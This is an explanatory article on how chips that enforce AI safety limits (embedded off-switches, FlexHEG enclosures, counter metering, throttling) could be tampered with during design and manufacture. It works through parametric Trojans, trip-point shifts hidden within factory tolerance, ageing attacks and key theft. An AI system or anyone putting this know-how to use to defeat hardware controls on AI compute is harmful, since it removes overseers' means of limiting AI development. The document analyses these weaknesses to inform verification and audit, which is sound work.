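# Supply-chain tampering with chips that enforce AI safety limits: shifts within manufacturing tolerance, verification and independent audits

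## What safety limits can a chip enforce, and why must its maker be trusted?

Supply-chain tampering is the secret alteration of a product between its design and its delivery. In a computer chip, it can take the form of a changed circuit, a weakened component or a stolen key, and the buyer has few ways of noticing. This matters to AI safety because some researchers want to build safety limits into the processors that train and run AI systems. An enforcement circuit is the part of a chip that imposes such a limit. It can be a meter that counts computation, a licence check, a throttle, or a sensor that reacts when somebody opens the casing. The circuit protects only if the factory builds it as designed, and whoever runs the factory could build one that passes inspection and fails later.

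The case for putting safety limits in hardware starts from the fact that data and algorithms are easy to copy and can cross borders in seconds. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can produce the ones that matter for AI. The workshop report *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) names Nvidia for design, the Taiwanese company TSMC for fabrication and the Dutch company ASML for the machines that fabrication needs. It cites a figure that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would leave almost all other chips unaffected. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts TSMC's share of the world's advanced semiconductors at over 90 per cent in the same year. This concentration makes it realistic to put an enforcement circuit into nearly every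 important AI chip, but it also means that one company's factories would make nearly every such circuit.

### The main proposals

The embedded off-switch puts the limit deepest in the silicon. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across an AI accelerator, a processor that does the heavy arithmetic of AI. Each block works independently. It generates a single-use random number, or nonce, and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever has the authority to permit use. That authority signs a licence valid only for that number. If the block finds the signature genuine, it adds to a stored usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with every operation the block controls. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its share of the chip's work.

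Each off-switch block controls a share of the chip's work, which might be part of an addition or the routing of data from one part of the chip to another. A fault in any share spoils the whole computation, so an attacker with a finished chip would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the logic next to them. Whether this repetition also helps against a dishonest foundry, the company that fabricates the chip, is a separate question. The blocks are off by default because an "off" signal might not reach a stolen chip in a shielded room. Petrie puts each block at under 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers that budget tight. Smartcards and payment terminals need extra circuitry to protect against voltage glitches and attackers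 who read secrets from a chip's power consumption, and he thinks the off-switch proposals have left out much of this circuitry.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, that seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a smaller "guarantee processor" that handles enforcement. Data and instructions pass through this processor on their way in and out. It could certify that a model's training took fewer than a given number of floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of AI) without revealing the actual number or anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, such as stopping the chip unless the owner installs a firmware update every three months. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and, in the stricter version, blows microscopic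 fuses that permanently disable the chip.

A FlexHEG can sit outside the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see the network card as the most promising component for outsiders to modify, because much of the traffic between accelerators already runs through it. Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would be safer, but they estimate that chips with the feature would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, from the day a manufacturer starts work, to replace chips without it at the frontier of AI development.

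Metering through performance counters would be cheaper, since the counters already exist. These small registers tally what a processor does, and engineers use them to find out why a program runs slowly. NVIDIA's *Measuring Workload Performance with Hardware Performance Counters* describes this use on the company's Grace processor, where the counters record floating-point operations among other events. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, read utilisation and energy counters once a minute for four weeks on 52 machines with four H100s each, during normal operation. To enforce a limit, a designer would add logic that compares a counter with a maximum set by a licence. Ansari, who takes the idea from an analysis by the RAND Corporation, rates it the weakest of the metering designs against a determined opponent, because firmware, the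 low-level software built into a device, can access the counters, and they weren't designed to resist tampering.

A newer proposal from Princeton, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., July 2026), would slow a chip down instead of stopping it. It would limit four features of the chip's memory system, chosen because restricting them slows AI work most: the size, delay and bandwidth of the large on-chip cache, and the rate of access to the small memories beside the processing cores. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80 per cent while a language model was reading its prompt. Multiplying the cache's delay by eight reduced performance by 80 per cent while the model was writing its answer. The mechanism needed fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, and the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to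 80,000 clock cycles. These results come from a simulation of an Nvidia A100, and no physical chip contains the mechanism.

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 hardware governance mechanisms into four tiers, from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He put on-chip metering, embedded off-switches and FlexHEG in the third, "requires R&D", which is for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, which would then take four more years to become widespread. The rating is slightly harsh on FlexHEG, since Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of a chip's power use, though this is only a small part of the design. Dynamic throttling was published after Ansari's survey, but would fall in the same tier by his definition.

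Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposed a simpler mechanism, a licence check that could be delivered as a firmware update within a year to existing chips with certain common security features. The H100 already checks that its firmware carries a valid signature and can prove its identity with keys stored on the chip. But Nvidia built those features for cloud customers who share machines, and according to the RAND analysis they do not protect the processor from physical attack.

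No factory has yet made one of the new enforcement circuits, so nobody has tampered with one during manufacture. Everything known about how such tampering would work comes from other kinds of chip.

### How a chip is made, and by whom

The company whose name is on an AI chip usually does not make it. A chip goes from idea to data centre roughly as follows, though firms differ in the order of the later steps.

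1. Design. Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia describe the circuit in a specialised programming language, and software translates the description into logic gates. The design firm controls this step, but not everything in it is the firm's own work. Chip designers buy in many ready-made blocks from outside suppliers, and an enforcement circuit could well be one of them.
2. Layout file. Software gives every transistor and wire a position, layer by layer. The design firm sends the resulting drawing to the foundry. It is the last complete description of the chip that the designer has produced and checked itself.
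3. Masks. The foundry, or a specialist mask maker, turns the drawing into masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer. It first adjusts the shapes to make up for the way light blurs at such small sizes, so the masks differ from the designer's drawing even when everyone is honest.
4. Wafer processing. The foundry builds up the layers on silicon discs 30 centimetres across, which takes something like three months. Wafers travel in lots, often of 25, and chips from one lot share some of their quirks. This step fixes the electrical character of every transistor, and the foundry alone controls it.
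5. Wafer test. The foundry measures small test structures printed between the chips. Then a machine touches each chip with fine needles and runs a test program that the designer wrote. The foundry or a contract test company operates the machine.
6. Packaging. The foundry or an assembly contractor cuts the wafer apart and mounts the good chips on a base, next to memory chips from another manufacturer.
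7. Final test. A contractor tests the packaged chips again, typically at more than one temperature. The designer chooses the tests and the pass limits, and the contractor reports the results.
8. Key provisioning. Equipment writes an identity and secret keys into each chip's one-time fuses. The H100 gets its keys in this way, during manufacture. The designer issues the keys, but the equipment may stand on a contractor's floor. Petrie's main off-switch design has no secret keys to write: it needs only a public key, which he would wire permanently into the circuit to prevent misconfiguration after manufacture. That takes one step out of the chain and puts more weight on the masks.
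9. Shipment. Freight companies, board makers and server builders handle the chip before it reaches the data centre.

At the end of this process, the designer has a drawing and test results, but it has not seen the inside of the chips it is selling. Anyone can check a software file for tampering by computing a short fingerprint of it and comparing that with the published one, since changing a single bit changes the fingerprint. Silicon has no such fingerprint. To learn what is physically in a chip of 80 billion transistors, somebody has to take it apart, which destroys it.

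The people who propose enforcement circuits know about this problem but mostly leave it for others to solve. Ma and Forzani assume that neither an AI system nor a human attacker can alter the hardware on the chip. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the FlexHEG idea, leaves the security of the assembly chain out of scope in a footnote. In the later overview, Petrie and colleagues say the supply chain for the enclosures and guarantee processors would have to be "secured and monitored to the satisfaction of all relevant parties", but they don't say how. Petrie and Aarne list backdoors inserted during design or manufacture among the threats, and they point out that under an international treaty the states subject to verification might themselves help design and make the devices. For the off-switch, Petrie proposes in a single sentence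 to audit the final design, then take apart and photograph a statistical sample of the finished chips.

Ansari gives the best reason to consider tampering during design and manufacture as well. Attacks on finished chips are hard to scale, because a laboratory that can edit one chip's circuits would have to repeat the work thousands of times. A backdoor inserted at the design firm, the foundry or the packaging plant reaches the whole production run at no extra cost.

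### Variation, tolerance and the factory's two kinds of test

A foundry cannot make two chips exactly alike. The parts of a modern transistor measure a few nanometres, and some layers are a few atoms thick, so small changes in heat, chemistry and light during manufacturing make one chip slightly faster than another, or make it use slightly more power. These differences between chips are called process variation.

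Since variation is unavoidable, every buyer has to decide how much to accept, and this accepted range is called the tolerance. A resistor marked "100 ohms, 5 per cent" may measure from 95 to 105 ohms, so a customer has no grounds to reject one that measures 96. Tight tolerances cost more because the factory has to throw away every part that falls outside them.

A parametric test measures an electrical property, such as a voltage, a current or a delay, and compares the reading with its tolerance. Checking with a meter that a household battery reads 1.5 volts is a parametric test. A functional test checks only whether a given input produces the right output. For example, a pocket calculator passes if it shows 56 when someone enters 7 × 8, and it can pass even if its battery is nearly flat. Chips go through both kinds of test, but a factory measures only selected properties and tries only a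 tiny fraction of the inputs a chip could receive.

Chip engineers and safety people use the word "threshold" for different things. A transistor is a switch, and its threshold voltage is the voltage at which it turns on, commonly a few tenths of a volt. This voltage varies from transistor to transistor. A safety threshold is the measured value at which a whole enforcement circuit acts, and "trip point" is a clearer name for it. If a sensor is designed to shut a chip down at 100 °C, that temperature is its intended trip point. But the sensor is made of transistors, and if their threshold voltages differ slightly from the design values, it may act at 97 °C or 103 °C instead. Threshold voltages shift the trip point in this way only in circuits that measure something physical.

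### Limits held as numbers, and limits that rest on measurement

Many proposed limits are counts rather than physical measurements. *Resourced Authority* (2026), for example, sets out a scheme in which a signed licence caps an AI agent's resource use. A layer on the accelerator meters use against this cap, which is below an absolute maximum fixed in the silicon. The cap has to be in units that hardware can count, such as FLOP, tokens (the fragments of text a language model handles), calls to outside tools, or running time. A cap of a million tokens is a string of bits that is the same on every correctly made chip, and process variation cannot turn it into 1,030,000. Such a limit has no manufacturing tolerance, so a chip that stores a different number is wrong.

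Unlike the other items in that list, running time depends on a physical quantity, the rate of an oscillator. An oscillator is a circuit that switches back and forth at a nearly steady rate, and a chip can track time only by counting its cycles. The embedded off-switch and FlexHEG also combine exact numbers with parts that have to measure something, while performance-counter metering and dynamic throttling store their limits only as numbers.

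| Enforcement circuit | Held as exact numbers | Resting on physical quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | Usage allowance, licence signature, public key | Electrical noise behind the random nonces |
| FlexHEG | Operation counts, lowest permitted firmware version | Clock, enclosure sensors, voltage and temperature monitors |
| Performance-counter metering | Counts and their maximum | None in the limit itself |
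| Dynamic throttling | Share of cache available, delays in clock cycles | None in the limit itself |

Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor block the accelerator if it has run too long without a new licence, as measured by a secure clock or a counter of processor cycles. If the clock runs 5 per cent slow, a 90-day licence lasts almost 95 days. They note that a cycle counter has a further drawback, because an owner can leave a chip idle and save up its permitted use for later.

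The off-switch is safe from re-used licences only because its 128-bit random numbers, called nonces, should practically never repeat. In Petrie's main design, the nonces come from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose timing jitters slightly from electrical noise. The version he cites takes about 70 transistors, and their physical properties determine how much the timing jitters. A single output can't show whether there was enough noise, since any 128 bits are a legitimate result. Petrie concedes that the integrity of random-number generators is hard to verify and suggests adding some blocks that don't use them.

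Tamper sensors are analogue, so each needs a trip point, the reading at which it raises an alarm. In Petrie and Aarne's account, the FlexHEG enclosure would have a fine conducting mesh in its walls, and a circuit would monitor the mesh's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge) for the change that a drill or probe causes. Other sensors would detect voltage glitches, radiation, laser light and sudden temperature changes. Trip points are hard to choose because an AI chip may give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so conditions inside the enclosure vary widely in normal use, and a false alarm could destroy a very expensive machine. Petrie and Aarne therefore list rare false positives among their design goals. This pushes designers towards wide margins, which also allow a sensor to be much less sensitive than intended without drawing attention.

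A dishonest foundry could still defeat the exact limits. It could alter the wiring so that a counter never reaches its maximum, or so that a licence check accepts a licence it should reject. But the chip's circuitry would then differ from the design, and someone who looked in the right place or tried the right input could find a definite discrepancy. Tampering with a measured limit may leave no such evidence. Suppose a temperature sensor is designed to act at 100 °C, with a tolerance that extends to 105 °C. The factory will ship a chip whose sensor acts at 103 °C, whether the shift came from sabotage or from ordinary manufacturing variation.

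## Who could tamper with a chip during manufacture, and has it happened?

Engineers call a malicious change to a chip's circuitry or physical properties a hardware Trojan. Many hardware Trojans stay dormant until a condition called a trigger occurs. Where someone works in the supply chain determines whether they could insert a Trojan into an enforcement circuit and how many chips it would affect. Altering the design affects every chip made from it, while tampering with a crate in a warehouse affects only the chips inside.

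| Step | What an insider can reach | Chips affected by one change | Who would have to help, or fail to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, including bought-in blocks | The circuit's description, in editable form | Every chip of that version | Colleagues who review and simulate the design |
| Layout file | The position of every transistor and wire | Every chip made from the file | Whoever compares the layout with the design |
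| Masks | The stencils for each layer | Every chip printed with the altered mask | Mask inspectors |
| Wafer processing | Heat, chemicals and timing | One wafer, one lot, or all chips if the standing recipe changes | Engineers who monitor the process |
| Wafer test and final test | Test programs, pass limits and results | No physical change, but altered chips can get through | Whoever made the change earlier |
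| Packaging | The bare chip and the parts mounted beside it | One chip or one batch | Suppliers of any added part |
| Key provisioning | Identities and secret keys | Every chip whose keys pass through the equipment | Possibly nobody, if the insider only copies keys |
| Shipment | Finished devices | One consignment | Freight or warehouse staff |

A lone process engineer could change the conditions for one lot, but foundries constantly monitor for drift because it ruins wafers. To sustain a change for years, the engineer would need help from the people who monitor the process, or an employer who wanted the change made. Testers can't add anything to the silicon, so they would be poor attackers on their own, though very useful to someone who can.

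*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study commissioned by Germany's agency for cybersecurity innovation, scores several of these positions for attack effort and impact. The effort score starts between 1, for an attacker who holds the circuit's original description, and 5, for one who holds only a finished device, depending on how much of the design the attacker would have to work out. The study halves that score if the attacker works outside the design owner's control, where suspicious behaviour is harder to notice. The impact score starts at 1, doubles for an attacker outside the owner's control, and doubles again for direct access to the design.

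An outside design house that receives the original description scores 0.5 for effort and 4 for impact, the worst combination in the study. A foundry that alters the layout scores 1.5 for effort and 4 for impact, and a packaging plant scores 2 on both. These scores are based on judgement, and they leave out how many chips a change reaches and how likely a test is to find it. The ranking is plausible, though, because design houses and foundries both hold the complete design while it is still easy to edit.

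Publishing the design of an enforcement circuit would further reduce the effort needed to tamper with it. Ansari notes that the FlexHEG proposal recommends open-source components for its guarantee processor so that outsiders can check the logic. A dishonest foundry could read the same files and skip much of the reverse engineering. This is a weak argument for secrecy, though, because the foundry gets the full layout anyway, and secrecy would leave outside reviewers with nothing to check.

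### Which partners make an attack worse

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), grades threats according to which parties collude, whereas most threat models consider one dishonest party at a time. To use its method, an analyst first identifies what the adversary wants and which kind of attack would achieve it. The analyst then works out at which stages of a chip's life the attack is possible, rates each combination of conspirators, and decides which stages are worth the cost of securing.

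Rekhi and colleagues count three parties who can insert a hardware Trojan: the designer, the manufacturer, and the integrator, who combines in-house and bought-in blocks into one design. On their scale of 0 to 10, all three acting together score 10. The score falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, so the designer is the most valuable conspirator. A designer knows the circuit well enough to choose a trigger that almost never occurs by accident, whereas a manufacturer, they argue, has to add hardware that an inspector might find.

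The scale only ranks threats by severity, so a threat rated 8 is worse than one rated 6 by an unknown amount. It also rates what a group of conspirators could do, but ignores how likely the group is to form or stay quiet. Sisejkovic and colleagues think an attack by several people may be more likely than an attack by one, because each participant has an easier job. In their example, an employee of the design's owner reveals what the chip is for, a design house inserts the Trojan, an assembler adds a part to the package, and an employee of the customer installs the chip in the intended aircraft. That may be right for a state that can place or recruit people in several firms, but for anyone else, each added conspirator increases the risk that someone will talk.

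The claim that a manufacturer must add hardware is doubtful for enforcement circuits that measure something. Sisejkovic and colleagues list a foundry attack that changes the properties of existing transistors without adding any. A foundry could move a sensor's trip point this way, so the NIST ranking probably understates the manufacturer's role in that case. The ranking fits better when limits are stored as exact numbers, because the attacker then has to change the logic. Matthew Hicks, a hardware security researcher at Virginia Tech, also thinks tampering is easier at the design stage. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, he compares it to writing software and says a stealthy, controllable Trojan is harder to insert at a foundry.

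The NIST severity scale for Trojans omits testing and key provisioning because nobody can insert a circuit at either step. Rekhi and colleagues nevertheless call testing critical, since a compromised tester would release chips that nobody had really checked. Their second example involves provisioning: a stolen design needs secret keys to work, so anyone who obtains the keys has the design. Similarly, if an enforcement circuit proves its identity with a secret key, a copied key could let a counterfeit pass as the genuine chip, even though the genuine chip contains no Trojan.

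### Adversaries in three tiers

Ansari sorts adversaries by their resources. Commercial actors, who want to avoid licence fees or reporting duties, would mostly attack the system's logic by modifying weakly protected firmware, disguising their workloads, or looking for mistakes in the licence check. Well-resourced non-state groups could also physically attack selected chips. With equipment that anyone can buy, they could infer a secret key from a chip's power consumption or disturb its voltage while it checks a licence. States also have laboratories that can open a chip and edit its wiring.

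He considers supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states because of its scale. He doesn't say so, but the highest tier also makes sense because the work needs skilled people inside a foundry or design firm, time to prepare, and some way to keep those people quiet. An intelligence service can recruit staff, and a government can put pressure on a company that depends on it for permits or subsidies. A single rogue employee could still do damage at the design stage, so the tier is a guide to who could tamper with chips reliably and at scale.

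For the first two tiers, Ansari wants circumvention to cost more than compliance. For states, he proposes a standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can't physically stop a country from diverting nuclear material but try to make sure they would find out. Tampering with a chip should likewise leave evidence that inspectors can find later, for instance by cutting the chip open or noticing inconsistencies in a registry. This works well against somebody who drills into a sealed enclosure but less well against a foundry, because a chip that left the factory with a weakened sensor has an unbroken enclosure and a correct registry entry. The only evidence may be a measurement inside the permitted range.

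### When the limit binds someone with influence over the factory

The usual threat model assumes an honest design owner and dishonest suppliers. Sisejkovic and colleagues adopt this model and set aside the case of an honest client whose chip designer is dishonest. But a government that demands an enforcement circuit is in that client's position, and the designer may not want the circuit at all. Nvidia has argued publicly against hardware that can disable its products. That isn't evidence that it would sabotage a circuit the law required, but the designer, which NIST ranks as having the most power to insert a Trojan, may also have a commercial reason to prefer a weak limit.

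The company that buys the chips has a stronger motive. An AI developer gains if its chips fail to stop at a limit, so it has no reason to tell anyone, whereas an airline with a sabotaged processor would complain as soon as something went wrong. The people who use a chip for years are normally the last who could notice a fault, but here they can't be relied on to report it. If they are part of the plot, they can also supply the trigger themselves when it suits them.

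Under a treaty, a state could have this motive. Ansari names TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States as the companies that dominated advanced logic manufacturing in 2023, so few governments have easy access to such a factory. China is investing heavily to build its own industry. If it joined a treaty and made its own AI chips, a factory under its government's authority would build the circuits meant to restrain that government. Chinese negotiators could raise the same objection to chips from an American factory.

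Making chips domestically helps only the country that does it, and only partly. Hicks expects spies and pressure on employees to be a problem in domestic foundries too.

### What the public record contains

The confirmed cases concern finished goods. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office set up a fictitious company, joined online marketplaces for military-grade chips and asked for part numbers that did not exist. It received at least 40 offers from vendors in China and obtained bogus parts from a handful of them. This was fraud, which did not require a Trojan, but it showed how easily a false part could enter the supply chain. Shipments have also been intercepted. A 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency, which Edward Snowden leaked and journalists published in 2014, describes staff diverting shipments of network equipment, installing surveillance implants and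 sending the boxes on to their targets.

The best-known allegation comes from a 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* report, which claimed that Chinese spies had implanted back doors in server motherboards used by prominent customers, including the US Department of Defense. All of those customers strongly denied it, according to Semiconductor Engineering, and the story remains unverified. The alleged tampering was with circuit boards, so even if the report were true, it would not be evidence that chips have been altered in a foundry. In their NIST paper, Rekhi and colleagues cite press coverage of the report as an example of hardware that leaks information but don't mention the denials, so a reader could easily take it for an established case.

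In an older case, a Syrian radar system failed to warn of an incoming airstrike. Sisejkovic and colleagues mention speculation that Trojans in its electronics caused the failure, and they classify the case as alleged.

Researchers have inserted many Trojans in the laboratory, both at the design stage and into finished layouts, and have made some of them in silicon. These experiments prove that the attack is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone attempts it, because the researchers had permission, knew the design and faced no penalty if somebody noticed.

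As of January 2023, Sisejkovic and colleagues knew of no confirmed hardware Trojan outside research. The NIST paper of June 2025 names none either. John Hallman, who works on hardware trust at Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, says the same in Semiconductor Engineering, but calls it "the party line" and adds that hardware firms are much more tight-lipped than software firms. A company that found a Trojan in its product might well keep quiet to protect its business.

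The lack of publicly known cases is only weak evidence that no foundry has inserted a Trojan. For a Trojan to become public, somebody has to examine the right part of the right chip with a method that can reveal the change, and then publish the finding. To illustrate with invented figures, if somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a foundry has at some point inserted a Trojan, and a 90 per cent chance that the public would have heard about it, hearing nothing should reduce the estimate to about 1 per cent. If the chance of the public hearing was only 5 per cent, which is closer to the real situation, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent.

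A better reason to think that foundry Trojans have been rare is that attackers usually have easier options, such as faulty software, stolen passwords or a diverted parcel, and a foundry that customers caught cheating could lose its business. This reason weakens as enforcement circuits improve. Hicks expects attackers to move down to the next layer as each one becomes more secure. Signed firmware and sealed enclosures close off the easier routes, which gives anyone still trying to escape the limit more reason to target the factory.

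### The buyer's fear of a back door

Buyers, by contrast, worry that the enforcement circuit itself gives a foreign government control over their machines. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20 chip, which Washington had cleared for sale to China about two weeks earlier. The regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. It demanded an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

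The question had some basis in American politics. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that US legislators were already proposing a Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for export-controlled AI chips. The proposal was not evidence that the H20 already had such a feature. But in August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) cited unnamed sources who said that Beijing had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

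Nvidia answered in full that month in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company denied that its chips contain such features and argued that they never should. Its main historical example was the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found flaws in it that others could exploit. Nvidia also compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

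Part of this argument doesn't apply to the published proposals for AI safety limits. Nvidia objects to secret back doors and to controls that work without the user's knowledge, but the mechanisms of the embedded off-switch and FlexHEG have been described openly. The objection to a single point of failure is harder to answer. Nvidia's processors run in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, and anyone who gained control of a universal off-switch could stop them all. Openness also doesn't make the buyer independent, because a Chinese company that fully understands the licence check still needs somebody abroad to keep issuing licences. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to accept this and mentions proposals to require the consent of several governments, though nobody has worked one out in detail.

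Factory tampering worsens two fears about licence checks, that a chip will escape its limit and that an outsider will shut down a customer who has followed every rule. A foundry that can alter a check to accept a false licence could also alter it to reject a valid one.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that some AI cloud providers outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where they are, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covered more than 100,000 processors. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program on the server that reads data from the chips and sends it to a service run by Nvidia. Reading data from a chip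 is different from switching it off, so the requirement doesn't contradict the denial of kill switches, but it gives foreign buyers more reason to ask what else a chip might report.

The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. By November 2026, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026), but the act was not yet law.

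Customers can read the source code of Nvidia's tracking program, but Nvidia's blog post describes no comparable way to check the chip itself. A buyer who wants to rule out a hidden switch would therefore need much the same physical evidence as a regulator who wants to know that a safety limit works.

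## How can a shifted safety threshold pass the factory's tests?

A parametric test checks whether a chip's reading lies within its tolerance, but doesn't show what caused that reading. A sensor that acts late because a furnace was slightly hot gives the same reading as one that an engineer deliberately made to act late.

Factories test chips for accidental defects, which can occur anywhere, but a saboteur can choose where to make a change so that it evades those tests. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) concludes that the self-tests built into chips are good at detecting defects but bad at detecting Trojans.

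Researchers call this kind of sabotage a parametric Trojan, though they disagree about how much the term covers. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues, 2015) defines it as a Trojan that makes a chip less reliable by weakening its existing components, in contrast to a functional Trojan, which adds or removes components. *A Design Methodology for Stealthy Parametric Trojans* (Ghandali, Becker and colleagues, 2016) defines it more widely, to include any change to the properties of transistors that needs no additional logic. The wider definition fits enforcement circuits better, because a sensor with a shifted trip point may still be reliable. A dopant-level Trojan changes the dopants in selected transistors, which are the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties.

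A parametric Trojan adds no components for an inspector to find, and the chip's wiring still matches the designer's drawing. The section on imaging discusses whether a microscope can reveal changed doping.

### An example with invented numbers

The following figures are illustrative and describe no real product. An enforcement circuit has a nominal trip point of 1.00, and the factory accepts any chip that measures between 0.94 and 1.06. Chips within a lot vary around the lot's average with a standard deviation of 0.01. The averages of different lots also vary, again with a standard deviation of 0.01. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of the values lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

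1. Independent variations combine by adding their squares. The overall standard deviation is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014.
2. For an honest foundry, each limit is 0.06 away from the average. That is 0.06 ÷ 0.01414, or 4.24 standard deviations.
3. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 1.1 values in 100,000 lie that far out on each side. About 2 honest chips in 100,000 therefore fail.
4. Now the foundry raises every trip point by 0.02, so the average is 1.02. The upper limit is only 0.04 away, or 2.83 standard deviations, and about 0.23 per cent of chips lie beyond it.
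5. The lower limit is now 0.08 away, or 5.66 standard deviations, and practically no chip lies beyond it. About 99.8 per cent of the altered chips pass.

The same steps give the pass rates for other shifts.

| Increase in every trip point | Chips that pass | Chips that fail, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.998% | 2 |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 20 |
| 0.02 | 99.8% | 230 |
| 0.03 | 98.3% | 1,700 |
| 0.04 | 92% | 7,900 |

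A single chip that measures 1.02 is hardly suspicious, since about 8 per cent of honest chips measure 1.02 or more. A reading of exactly 1.02 is 2.7 times as likely from the altered process as from the honest one. Someone who put the chance that the chip's production run had this shift at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to just under 3 in 1,000 after seeing the reading. The shift does increase the number of rejected chips about a hundredfold, which is one reason to compare many chips instead of judging them one at a time.

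Real measurements rarely follow a bell curve this far from the average, so a factory would probably see more than two failures in 100,000 even without tampering. That would make the extra failures caused by tampering harder to notice.

### What the shift is worth

The shift alone may gain the saboteur nothing, despite the large risk taken to make it. Suppose the designer has shown that the whole system stays safe even if the sensor doesn't act until 1.06. Every altered chip that passes the test acts at 1.06 or below, so the safety argument already covers it.

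This is a strong argument for worst-case design, but it depends on the designer working from the edge of the tolerance, the factory measuring honestly, and the chip staying within the tolerance in use. Nobody needs to know whether a shift was deliberate if all three conditions hold, but even a small shift can matter a good deal when one of them fails.

Suppose an attack causes a disturbance that the sensor reads as 1.03. The typical untampered sensor, which designers sometimes argue from, trips at 1.00 and catches it. Only about 1.7 per cent of untampered sensors have a trip point above 1.03 and miss it. After the shift of 0.02, about 24 per cent miss it. The tolerance hasn't changed, and nearly all the chips still pass the factory's tests.

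Designers are more likely to make this mistake when the tolerance is wide. If the sensors in a FlexHEG enclosure needed a tolerance from 0.70 to 1.30, worst-case design would require the system to be safe with a sensor that acts 30 per cent late. That may be impossible or too expensive, and a designer who gives up on it will probably design for the typical sensor instead.

Safety arguments can also fail when they treat several sensors as independent. Suppose a chip has three of the sensors from the example, and any of them can raise the alarm. A designer who assumes independence multiplies the three chances of missing the disturbance and gets about 5 in a million. This is too low even for an honest foundry, because the three sensors come from the same lot and share its deviation from the average. If they are otherwise independent, all three miss the disturbance on about 9 in 10,000 untampered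 chips. After the shift, all three miss it on about 7 in 100 chips.

The security blocks in Petrie's proposed embedded off-switch check their licences independently, but one foundry makes all of them using the same process, so a change to that process can weaken every block at once.

Cautious design can hide tampering. *LASCA* (2020), which proposes to detect Trojans by measuring how long signals take to cross a chip, points out that pessimistic margins leave most signal paths with time to spare, and neither the designer nor the test engineer can see how much. An untrusted foundry could use this hidden slack to slow a signal without causing any error. The designer also can't assume the simulation model is accurate, because the foundry releases it soon after a new process is ready for production, and the process then drifts. Some disagreement between chip and model is therefore normal even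 without tampering.

### Shifts that prepare a later failure

Worst-case design protects a chip only under the conditions the designer considered. A change can be small during testing and grow later, or it can matter only when the chip is hot or its supply voltage is low.

The idea that a foundry could exploit ageing predates most research on parametric Trojans. Shiyanovskii, Wolff and colleagues (2009) point out in *Exploiting Semiconductor Properties for Hardware Trojans* that manufacturers control their processes tightly enough to guarantee a lifetime of ten years or more. The rate of wear depends exponentially on some properties of the chip, so a small change in manufacturing could shorten its life to a few years or even months. When new, the chip would still measure within the accepted variation. Factories don't check each chip for early wear, because even accelerated ageing tests take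 days.

The reasoning is plausible, but Shiyanovskii and colleagues worked it out from published equations for wear and left simulations to future work. Ageing is also hard to control. It changes the odds that a part will fail early, so the saboteur can't choose the day, and some parts will fail in the wrong way. An off-switch block is off by default, so a worn-out block would more likely stop the chip than free it from its limit. Early wear therefore looks more useful for disabling a customer's machines than for escaping a limit.

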